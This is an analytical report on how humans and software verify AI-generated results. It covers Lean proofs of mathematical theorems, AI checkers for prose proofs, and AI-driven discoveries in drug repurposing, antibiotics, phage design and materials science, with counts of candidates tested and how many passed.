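Sometimes the Lean file doesn't contain the advertised theorem. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed so. A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean proof covers one such space. That is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the claim that infinitely many exist depends on the papers.

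### The ten proofs of August 2026

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much a person would have to read to check that the statements are faithful for the ten results that OpenAI published on August 1, each with a Lean proof. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, so a reader could skip more than 99.7 percent of the material. The statement for one of the most disputed results, on Connes's rigidity conjecture, is 223 lines long.

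But the statements also introduced 218 definitions, often for standard ideas. The statement on the closest vector problem, a lattice problem that matters for cryptography, has 40, including its own version of a Turing machine. Someone who knows both the field and Lean has to compare each definition with its usual meaning. OpenAI's files label the whole collection "agent-reviewed", meaning that another AI had checked it.

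Neither author is a mathematician. Kallel is a strategy consultant and El Louadi works at a management institute in Tunis. They take no position on whether the proofs are right. Their counts are easy to reproduce from the public files. They did not time anyone reading the statements, but they estimate that the Connes statement would take an afternoon to read and days to certify.

Their comparison with the unit distance disproof is weaker. They contrast the August results with the human-verified account of that proof, which mathematicians published on the day of OpenAI's announcement. But those mathematicians must have started work before then, so the contrast shows the value of recruiting experts in advance. It is little evidence of how fast a field can judge a proof it has never seen.

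### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Mathematicians can build a larger object, called a von Neumann algebra, from any group. Different groups can produce the same algebra. For example, the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group when added with carrying (ignoring any third digit) and a different group when added without carrying, but both groups have the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen to groups that meet two conditions. The first, the ICC condition, requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), is a kind of rigidity that limits how the group can act on a Hilbert space.

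OpenAI's counterexample uses a far more elaborate version of the binary trick. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026), which presents a different counterexample found at about the same time, explains what the two have in common. Each group combines an infinite commutative group *D* with a second group *H* that acts on it. The algebra depends on how *H* moves the points of a space built from *D*, but not on the rule for adding elements of *D*. OpenAI kept *H* and changed the addition, so that one of its two groups has elements of order four and the other has none.

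A day after OpenAI's announcement, J. L. Nielsen posted a paper rejecting the disproof. According to the Chinese news report *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), Nielsen had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups met neither condition. Nielsen acknowledged not having checked in the code whether the other group was ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the paper, other readers found an apparent error in its group theory, and some questioned its provenance. In mid-September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, was still sharing the paper's abstract, which concludes that the conjecture remains open.

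The objection is hard to reconcile with how Lean works. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way, so the kernel has checked that the groups in the theorem satisfy it. Yet they describe the dispute as being about whether OpenAI's lemmas on ICC apply to the groups it used. The kernel settles this when it matches each lemma with its inputs. Even if the groups in the Lean file differed from those in the manuscript, the conjecture would still be false, because any two groups with the listed properties are a counterexample.

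A faulty definition could still undermine the result, and Kallel and El Louadi raise a real question about OpenAI's definition of property (T). The definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same "universe" as the group, where universes are Lean's way of keeping collections from becoming too large. This restriction is harmless for countable groups like these, because if a countable group lacks property (T), some separable Hilbert space is enough to show it, and every universe contains a copy of every separable Hilbert space.

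Connes's original conjecture is false, and showing this no longer depends on accepting OpenAI's definitions, because Zhou has also disproved it. Zhou had drafted the proof with help from GPT-5.6 Sol by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. It is written in ordinary mathematical prose, and Zhou thanks three professors for comments and another mathematician for reading it carefully. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a Lean version that takes some facts as given. The reference site MathWorld presents OpenAI's family of groups as also answering a further question. Neither counterexample settles the narrower version of the conjecture, about lattices in higher-rank Lie groups, which Zhou describes as closer to the conjecture's geometric origins.

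The second counterexample was very useful because it let mathematicians settle the conjecture without agreeing about the first one. Kallel and El Louadi, however, saw the appearance of more AI-generated counterexamples as a sign that the debate was getting worse.

### Can AI check what a statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi claim that nobody can mechanize the fidelity check, even in principle. They argue, following the philosopher James Fetzer, that a formal check can only compare two formal objects. To check a Lean statement against a question in English, someone first has to translate the question into formal language, and then someone has to check that translation too. This series of checks can end only when a person judges that some formal text means what was intended.

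The argument shows that fidelity cannot be formally proved, but it does not show that a person must judge it. A language model can read a paper in English and a statement in Lean and compare them directly, as a mathematician does. Both can make mistakes, and which of them makes fewer is an empirical question.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence so far. Over ten months, the team wrote Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal, using Mathlib's definitions wherever they could. People with experience in Lean reviewed every statement in depth. The team then ran three rounds of AI audits, using Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 again.

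The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 human formalizations, or 22 percent. For seven more papers, they found that the published theorem itself was false as written because it left out a condition. Most of these errors were trivial. For example, one inequality fails when a certain quantity equals 1, because its logarithm is then 0. The audits found nothing mathematically significant in the other 32.

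So AI caught errors that careful experts had missed, in the check that Kallel and El Louadi consider impossible to mechanize. Their claim that nothing can reduce the work it takes looks wrong. But people still decided which of the AI's findings were real, and Browning and colleagues give no count of false alarms. The team also had to ask some authors what they had meant, and thanks twelve of them for answering questions. Even if an AI had emailed those questions, the authors would still have had to answer them.

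Errors are also common in larger collections. By October 2, 2026, contributors to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's library of formal statements, had made 511 corrections to a collection of 3,604 statements. That is about 14 corrections per 100 statements, although some statements may have needed more than one.

Writing good statements may now take longer than formalizing the proofs. The team worked on the 50 Annals statements for ten months and released them in August 2026. Within seven weeks, AI systems had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40. The theorems already had published proofs, so the systems did not have to discover new ones. The theorems are also among the easier ones in the journal to state. The team rated 207 papers on how hard their main theorems would be to state, and 36 of the 50 it completed are in the easiest of five levels. In some fields, Mathlib still lacks the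 definitions needed to state the results.

### Why checking the Riemann hypothesis took only a day

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encode how the primes are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which volunteers certified both the proof and its statement as correct. They applied four tests that Buzzard had set out a week earlier: the statement must be right, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid.

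The main reason for the speed was that the statement already existed. It is part of Mathlib, and the refereed paper *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it sixteen months before the proof. It is also very short: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

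Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know what they proved. The rest of the checking mostly took computing power. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the con-leche kernel accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, while an older independent kernel took about 28 minutes on 80. Preparing the proof took longer than these final checks because the proof had 175,187 separate modules to compile.

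The problem's fame also helped, because dozens of people compiled the code and reported the result. By contrast, when Buzzard wrote about OpenAI's October theorems more than a month after their release, nobody had run all four tests systematically. Few people had the same incentive to run the tests on hundreds of less famous theorems, even though the tests were not especially difficult.

Alpöge's release also covered related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and readers had more to check there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statements for these functions were new, not part of Mathlib. Two of them must use "<" rather than "≤", because with "≤" genuine zeros would make the statement false, and a reader has to understand this to check them.

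A proof's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to check that the proof answers the right question. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an added force has about 230,000 lines of Lean, less than 2 percent of the length of Alpöge's. Yet Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, records a dispute over whether the OpenAI proof's formal statement captures the informal one.

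### Checking proofs in ordinary prose

Many mathematicians still write their proofs only in prose. AI can check these too, but it can't guarantee that they are correct. In October 2026, Nie and colleagues built a filter called OSVerify to make these checks more reliable. One AI component looks for possible errors, and another decides whether each one is real.

The error finder reads the whole solution, then divides it into two parts, and may divide those again. It looks for mistakes in each part with access to the full solution, since a step can look wrong out of context. It flags possible mistakes liberally, so many of its complaints are false or trivial. The validator then examines one complaint at a time and classifies it as false, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats each judgment 16 times. OSVerify rejects a solution if the validator classifies any single complaint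 as serious in enough of these judgments.

This works better than asking for a verdict on the whole proof because assessing a specific objection is easier than finding one. When the same model judged individual objections instead of whole solutions, its score on a standard measure of how well it separated good from bad rose from 0.68 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance.

A filter like this has two error rates. It can reject a valid solution, which may cost the project a discovery, or let an invalid one through, which costs an expert's time. Suppose that a share *p* of the candidates is valid, that the filter wrongly rejects a share *F* of the valid ones, and that it correctly rejects a share *T* of the invalid ones. For each valid solution that survives, the experts have to read this many candidates on average:

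1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))

If one candidate in ten is valid, experts without a filter read ten candidates per valid solution. On research problems from First Proof, with false rejections capped at 5 percent, a simple filter in which one model votes 16 times on the whole solution rejected 35.9 percent of the invalid candidates, while OSVerify rejected 58.0 percent. With the same share of valid candidates, experts would read about seven candidates per valid solution using the simple filter and about five using OSVerify.

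Across three sets of problems, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions left for people to check by 46 percent on average compared with voting, and by 57 percent after the team trained the validator. The team deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems at the limit of a model's ability. In the main results, however, they set the rejection threshold using the same valid solutions they measured performance on, so the filter might do worse on a new batch. A stricter limit on false rejections can also make the filter useless. When the team allowed none on a set of competition problems, the untrained version with one of the models filtered out no wrong solutions.

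The team then ran OSVerify with a frontier model on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. But the main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after the authors made corrections, so a paper with a genuine mistake should not automatically count as a discarded result. The checker saved experts from having to find the errors themselves, but they still had to decide whether each one mattered.

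OSVerify also found a mistake in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed the mistake. According to Liu, who worked on both OSVerify and the proof, those systems were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, which suggests that the method of checking mattered more than the strength of the model. The case also shows that 12 AI approvals are not 12 independent pieces of evidence, since similar models can miss the same error. But this is one success that OSVerify's developers chose to report, so it does not show how often OSVerify would beat the other reviewers.

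### Doing the human work in advance

When people prepare the questions carefully, software can reject failed proofs without a mathematician's help. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, more than 300 attempts failed, and no mathematician had to referee them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a program called Comparator checks each AI submission against a trusted statement and accepts it only if it proves that identical statement, or its negation, using permitted axioms. The AI works in a separate container and cannot tamper with the checker.

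Bloom did most of the novelty and significance checks in advance by picking only open problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He had to review machine-written statements for just 17 problems. The other 50 statements came from Formal Conjectures, so the benchmark also relied on that library's contributors. The library has needed many corrections, so a surprisingly easy solution would be a good reason to reread the statement.

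This preparation takes the same amount of work however many systems take the test. With five systems, people had to prepare one statement for every five attempts, and testing five more would halve the human work per attempt. The preparation also stays useful when someone else solves the problems. By October 29, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been resolved, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

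The arrangement depends on having a good question in advance. It would not help much with an AI that proposes its own conjectures or definitions, since people would have to judge the fidelity and significance of each new one. It also does not suit areas of mathematics that Lean cannot yet express.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because of a social process in which people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work. They thought formal verifications of computer programs could never earn this kind of trust because nobody would read anything so long and tedious. Kallel and El Louadi think the argument still holds for AI-written proofs. They accept that mechanical checking works, but think it takes readers to make a result trustworthy.

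This argument has not held up well as a claim about correctness. Nobody had read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof when the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in it. Several independently written programs had checked every step. Human readers get tired and skip the boring parts, which is presumably how seven theorems in a leading journal came to lack a necessary condition. Those omissions did little harm, though, because specialists knew what the authors meant, and that shared understanding comes from the social process.

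The objection is stronger when it concerns what mathematicians learn from a proof. Liu recalls the long debate over the 1976 proof of the four color theorem, which no person could survey in full. People had at least devised the strategy for that proof, and the computer worked through the cases. The communities that certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were still looking forward to explanations of its new ideas. The unit distance disproof shows why such explanations matter. Mathematicians rewrote it in readable form in May, and by August OpenAI could list five papers that built on it, including one showing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers.

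Formal proofs increasingly appear before anyone has written such an explanation. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes researchers using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalization but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They warn that formalization done poorly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

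AI-written Lean may also be harder for people to follow. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the histories of nine large human projects and asked three AI models to take the next step at each point. Between 59 and 92 percent of the models' edits went to definitions with an explicit "sorry" gap, compared with 19 percent of the human edits. The models made larger changes and almost never deleted anything, while people spent more effort on the densely connected middle of an argument. The study did not test whether readers found the results harder to understand. It used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which are older than the models that produced the autumn's proofs.

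## How much testing stood behind AI discoveries in biology?

In four well-known AI projects in biology, laboratories tested between three and nearly 300 candidates per round, and 5 to 67 percent passed. Almost all of these tests used cells or bacteria in a dish, and only one project went on to treat infected mice. Before the laboratory work began, software and people had discarded between about two dozen and 29 million candidates.

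### Why the last check is an experiment

Testing whether a drug kills leukemia cells takes a laboratory experiment, because no program can certify the result as Lean certifies a proof. Someone has to obtain the drug, grow the cells, expose them to several doses and measure how many survive, which uses up materials and can take weeks. A bad candidate takes about as much work to test as a good one. A referee can stop reading a proof at the first fatal error, but a laboratory has to make the molecule and run the whole experiment to learn that it does nothing.

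Research teams discard as many candidates as they can before laboratory testing. An AI model generates the candidates, and software removes those that look unlikely to work, unsafe or too similar to something known. Specialists in the disease choose a few of the rest. Chemists or a commercial supplier make the molecule or the DNA, and laboratory biologists run an assay, a standard test of one effect, such as whether bacteria stop growing. Other researchers may then test the successful candidates in animals. Any clinical trials come years later.

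Most of the candidates discarded in biology were never tested. A biologist who tests 22 molecules out of 29 million has only a prediction that the others would not work, whereas the mathematicians who rejected 137 of Aletheia's proofs had found something wrong with each one.

### When software does most of the discarding

A team at MIT used generative AI to design more than 36 million molecules that might kill drug-resistant bacteria, according to *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (MIT News, 2025). More than 29 million were aimed at *Staphylococcus aureus*, which causes the infections known as MRSA. Filters reduced these to about 90, and the team was able to synthesize and test 22. Six had strong effects on resistant bacteria in a dish. The best, DN1, cleared a skin infection in mice.

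The other target was gonorrhea. Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) report in *Cell* that the whole project synthesized 24 compounds, seven of them active. If both counts cover the same compounds, the gonorrhea result comes from two molecules, one of which worked.

The laboratory yield for *S. aureus* was 27 percent. About 68 other molecules passed the filters but were never tested. Some may be good antibiotics, so the assay's discard rate shouldn't include them. Both of the project's lead compounds worked in mice, but the nonprofit Phare Bio is still modifying them.

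Some of the testing may also have happened before the AI designed anything. Fierce Biotech's *Generative AI models build new antibiotics starting from a single atom* mentions a model trained on a library of about 40,000 chemicals. Such models usually learn from earlier laboratory results which chemicals kill bacteria, and a funnel that starts with the first AI-designed molecule leaves out that earlier work.

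Building the filters can also take a lot of expert work. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They generated thousands of genomes based on a natural phage called ΦX174, synthesized nearly 300 and obtained 16 working phages, a yield of about 5 percent. That yield is impressive because a single mutation can make such a genome useless.

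Their software removed genomes of the wrong length or chemical composition and favored genomes likely to infect the intended strain of *E. coli*. It also selected for differences from natural phages, which automated part of the novelty check. The team wanted to check the genes too, but none of six widely used gene-finding programs could identify all 11 genes in the natural virus ΦX174, because some of the genes overlap. A filter that used any of these programs and required all 11 genes would have rejected ΦX174, so the team wrote its own.

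To see whether the new phages could be useful, King and colleagues then tested a mixture of them against two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. The mixture quickly overcame both strains, while a comparable mixture of natural phages failed. According to CAS, a chemical information service, the number of designs to build and screen rises much faster with genome length than the cost of computing does, so longer genomes will need far more laboratory work.

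### When experts choose from a short list

Google's Co-Scientist is a set of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, used it to look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, they showed the 30 top-ranked drugs to oncologists, who chose five for testing and left out the other 25 (83 percent). Three of the five reduced the survival of leukemia cells in the laboratory.

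Some of those candidates already had supporting evidence. In a second round, the team asked for drugs that nobody had repurposed for this leukemia and that had no preclinical evidence. Experts again picked three from the top of the list, and one, KIRA6, worked. The samples are far too small to show that choosing novel drugs lowered the success rate, though it probably did. The paper describes the first selection as having "meticulous expert oversight" but does not report how many hours the oncologists spent on it.

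The Co-Scientist team had entered 203 research goals into the system by February 2025, and describes laboratory tests in three areas of biomedicine. In one of these areas, researchers had already done the main experiment but had not yet published it. They had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by attaching to the tails of different phages. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis, produced within two days, was the same mechanism. The researchers could check it easily because they already knew the answer. Anyone without their results would still have had to do the experiments.

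Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary AI models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first overall, with an average rank of 2.36. Without ties, the ranks of four systems always average 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight. Co-Scientist had a much clearer lead in the tournament ratings, but those came from automated judging. Gottweis and colleagues caution that even the experts' ratings are not an objective measure of quality.

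Robin, a system built by the research organization FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with one that analyzes laboratory data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina engulf and clear away debris, and listed 30 existing drugs and other compounds that might do this. A tournament ranked them, and the team tested the top five. One of these, Y-27632, looked promising. Robin then suggested more drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

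Besides carrying out Robin's experimental plans, the team had to work out the details, because the plans were only outlines. Robin's data analysis also relied heavily on prompts written by experts in the field. The preprint does not report how long it took to work out the details or write the prompts.

| Project | Candidates before human selection | Tested | Worked | Most demanding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
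| MIT antibiotics for *S. aureus* (2025) | About 90, filtered from over 29 million | 22 | 6 | Mice |
| Phage genomes (2026) | Thousands before filtering | Nearly 300 | 16 | Resistant bacteria |
| Co-Scientist, leukemia, first round (2026) | 30 | 5 | 3 | Cell lines |
| Co-Scientist, leukemia, second round (2026) | A ranked list | 3 | 1 | Cell lines |
| Robin, first round (2025) | 30 | 5 | 1 singled out | Retinal cells |
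| Robin, second round (2025) | Not given | 10 | 1 singled out | Retinal cells |

### What a positive test leaves open

Two of the leukemia drugs show how little a positive result in a dish may mean. Very low doses of binimetinib, the most striking success of Co-Scientist's first round, stopped leukemia cells from growing. But an earlier clinical trial had found that the drug alone did little for patients with a particular mutation whose leukemia had resisted or returned after many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. Later in the same paper, however, the system's analysis of clinical factors identified frail, heavily pretreated patients as good candidates for the drug, and that group is similar to the one in the disappointing trial.

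The team tested KIRA6 on four lines of leukemia cells, with non-leukemia cells as a control. The drug was 18 times as potent against one leukemia line as against the control cells, and only slightly more potent against another. Harming the remaining two took roughly five and ten times the dose that harmed the control cells. The drug could still be useful against one subtype of the disease, which is how Gottweis and colleagues interpret the result. A table that records KIRA6 only as "worked" omits the differences between the cell lines.

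In biology, testing fidelity means checking whether the assay measures what matters in the disease. Robin suggested measuring how well retinal cells engulf fragments of photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells whose debris they clear in the eye. The team used fluorescent beads instead because these were available. A drug that makes cells swallow more beads may also help them clear natural debris, and clearing more debris may slow the disease, but the bead test doesn't show either effect.

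Analysts can also disagree about the size of an effect. In the May 2025 preprint, Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Later accounts put Robin's figure at 1.89, close to the human one. Both analyses found that the drug had an effect, so counting hits alone would not have revealed the fourfold exaggeration. Such disagreements arise partly because analysts have to decide which cells to count, and reasonable people choose differently. FutureHouse tried to reduce this problem by running the AI's analysis up to ten times and looking for a consensus.

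The version of the Robin study that *Nature* published in May 2026 included further validation in primary human cells, according to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026). These cells are taken directly from human tissue and usually model the body better than long-established cell lines do. But the drugs still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper.

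### How scientists graded Kosmos

Most of these projects report only what happened to the candidates they tested. Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, is unusual because its developers also had scientists check a sample of statements from its reports, including ones that turned out to be wrong. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal. Its agents spend up to 12 hours analyzing the data, searching the literature and proposing new hypotheses, sharing their findings through a common store of information. Kosmos then writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

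In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted the statements into results of data analysis, claims from the literature, and interpretations that combined the two. Expert scientists then tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in published work. The experts could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to check each claim without following the system's reasoning.

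The experts could at first answer "supported", "refuted" or "unsure". The team then reviewed the unsure cases, clarified any statement that was badly worded or incomplete, and asked for a definite verdict on it. This was a sensible way to test whether the underlying claims were true, but ordinary readers have nobody to clarify unclear sentences, so the audit may make the reports look somewhat easier to use than they are.

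The paper gives percentages, from which it is possible to work out the counts.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos was much less reliable when it interpreted its results. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths, but it is believable that they were less accurate. Mitchener and colleagues think this is because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noticed that it made claims that were too strong.

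One of the paper's seven discoveries shows the same pattern. Kosmos looked for proteins that might influence scarring of the heart muscle, and its statistical analysis agreed with a human one on 31 of 32 proteins. Both ranked the protein SOD2 first. Kosmos then suggested that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting a binding site for a small RNA molecule. When the researchers looked up the molecule's predicted binding sites, none overlapped with the variant. The calculation was sound but the proposed explanation was doubtful, and discovering this took someone who knew to check the binding sites.

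The audit did not test whether Kosmos had chosen worthwhile analyses. The paper describes seven runs, one for each discovery, but does not report how many the team carried out in total. For three of the discoveries, preliminary runs had produced different results depending on how people prepared the data, and the paper does not show those results. Three of the seven discoveries reproduced findings that researchers had already made, so they were much easier to check, as was Co-Scientist's bacterial hypothesis.

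An average Kosmos report describes three or four discoveries, each supported by about 25 claims. At the accuracy found in the audit, about five of the 25 would be wrong, and the reader wouldn't know which. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that picking out the valuable discoveries takes expert scientists a long time, and that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. These figures describe a system from November 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

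### Where "six months of work" came from

Edison Scientific's best-known claim about Kosmos is that one run does the equivalent of six months of a scientist's work. The paper contains two estimates. The lower one is based on an average run, which reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. The team assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for an analysis, which gives 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month.

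This estimate measures activity, so it would be the same if most of the papers were irrelevant and half of the analyses produced nothing useful. A human expert would probably not have read 1,500 papers to reach the same conclusions, and might have skipped many of the analyses.

The higher estimate comes from seven academic groups who had collaborated on the project. They judged how long the findings from a full run would have taken them, and their answers averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months. Findings are a better basis for an estimate than activity, but the groups were guessing, and they already knew what the findings were. By their estimates, quadrupling the number of research cycles from 5 to 20 only about doubled the equivalent human time.

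Neither estimate subtracts the time that people spent preparing the data or checking the reports. The team's own assumptions give a rough idea of how much time this leaves out. Each discovery rests on eight or nine agent runs, so a report with three or four discoveries rests on 24 to 36. If all of these were data analyses, repeating them by hand at two hours each would take 48 to 72 hours. That is much less than four months, so this checking would not cancel the claimed saving. But the calculation excludes the time needed to search for earlier work and judge whether a finding matters, which Mitchener and colleagues did not measure.

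### Ordinary screening discards most candidates too

None of these discard rates would surprise drug researchers. A conventional screen can test thousands of compounds to find a handful worth pursuing, and most of those fail later. Nobody spent hours on each of the 29 million molecules that MIT's software generated, so the number discarded is a poor measure of the human work involved. It seems more useful to compare the yield of an AI's shortlist with that of a shortlist made some other way, using the same assay and the same definition of success.

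By that standard, 27 percent for the antibiotics and 60 percent for the first leukemia drugs are hard to interpret. Both rates are far higher than in a typical screen of a large chemical library, but experts or filters had already removed the weakest candidates. Some of the leukemia drugs also had evidence behind them before Co-Scientist suggested them, so an oncologist with a few days to search the literature might have produced a similar list. The same is true of Robin's first hit. Robin's literature search included a paper showing that Y-27632 helps certain retinal cells engulf debris, and ripasudil belongs to the same class of drugs. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse said it knew of nobody who had proposed this class for dry macular degeneration, and its scientists were not bothered when people called the idea obvious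 in retrospect.

The phage study compared its successful designs with a mixture of natural phages. This comparison shows that the designs were useful, but it doesn't show that the yield of 5 percent was high. A baseline for the yield would be the share of genomes that still work after biologists make a similar number of changes to ΦX174 by other methods.

Co-Scientist's work on liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) comes closest to a baseline for yield. In *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 drugs on miniature livers grown from human cells. Two of the three drugs that the AI had recommended reduced scarring. The journal version covers 25 drugs, of which five worked. Again two were AI recommendations, and the other three were drugs that researchers already knew to be effective against scarring.

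If the AI still had three recommendations, then two of them worked, compared with none of the 19 other drugs, excluding the three known successes. Had the two new hits fallen at random among those 22 drugs, both would have been AI picks only about 1 percent of the time, which is decent evidence that the AI chose better than chance. Whether it chose better than a liver specialist depends on why the researchers included the other 19. The AI did very well if they expected those drugs to work, but its result is less impressive if they included some for other reasons, such as to compare how different drugs affect the tissue.

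Existing methods should allow a direct comparison between Robin and conventional screening. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had already used a conventional screen to find drugs that make human retinal cells engulf more photoreceptor fragments. Robin suggested using such fragments, but its developers used beads instead. Another conventional study, *Epithelial phenotype restoring drugs suppress macular degeneration phenotypes in an iPSC model*, found two drugs that reduced the deposits typical of macular degeneration in lab-grown cells. Its abstract names the two drugs but not how many the team screened, so reporting successes without the number of candidates tested is not unique to AI developers.

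A laboratory could run Robin's top picks, an expert's picks and a random sample of approved drugs through the same test, without telling the people analyzing the results which group each drug came from. Testing some of the AI's lowest-ranked candidates would also show how many good ones it misses. Approved drugs are the easiest to start with because a laboratory can buy them. Testing low-ranked designs for new antibiotics would require chemists to first make molecules that the software had predicted to be useless.

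## How many AI-predicted materials survived expert checks?

In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, announced 41 new inorganic compounds. Chemists who rechecked the data concluded that none was new. The team has since cut its count to 36 and says "new" meant only new to the laboratory's software. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard when they tried to make 34 compounds from databases of calculated structures (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). Eight formed as ordered crystals, and three of those were entirely new.

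### From a calculation to a crystal

A materials prediction starts with a crystal structure, which specifies the element on every site of a repeating pattern. A computer then estimates the structure's energy, usually with density functional theory, an approximate way to calculate how electrons behave. The compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Such a compound lies on the "convex hull", a boundary on a graph of energy against composition.

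An expert checks whether the calculation included all the competing compounds and whether the energies are reliable. Databases often disagree about which materials are stable. Of the 31 targets that Di Gianluca and colleagues found in more than one database, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another.

Chemists then try to make the compound, for example by grinding powders together and heating them. A failed attempt does not disprove the prediction, because a different recipe might work. To identify the product, they shine X-rays on it and record how strongly it scatters them at each angle. The regular layers of atoms in a crystal produce peaks at particular angles, so each structure has a characteristic pattern, although two structures can have almost identical patterns.

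In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would give. It then adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. Even if the fit is good, the expert still has to check whether known compounds, leftover ingredients or a mixture of both would fit just as well, and whether anyone has reported the compound before.

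### How disorder makes an old compound look new

Sodium chloride and potassium chloride have the same crystal structure. In a crystal that contains both metals, sodium and potassium can occupy the metal sites at random, in any proportion. Chemists call this a solid solution and describe the crystal as disordered. If each metal occupied its own set of sites, the crystal would be ordered, and it would count as a different material with different properties.

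Standard calculations can't put a fraction of an atom on a site, so the big databases list only ordered structures. A program can therefore predict a "new" ordered compound when chemists have known the disordered version for decades. High temperatures favor disorder, so heating the ingredients in a furnace often produces the known version.

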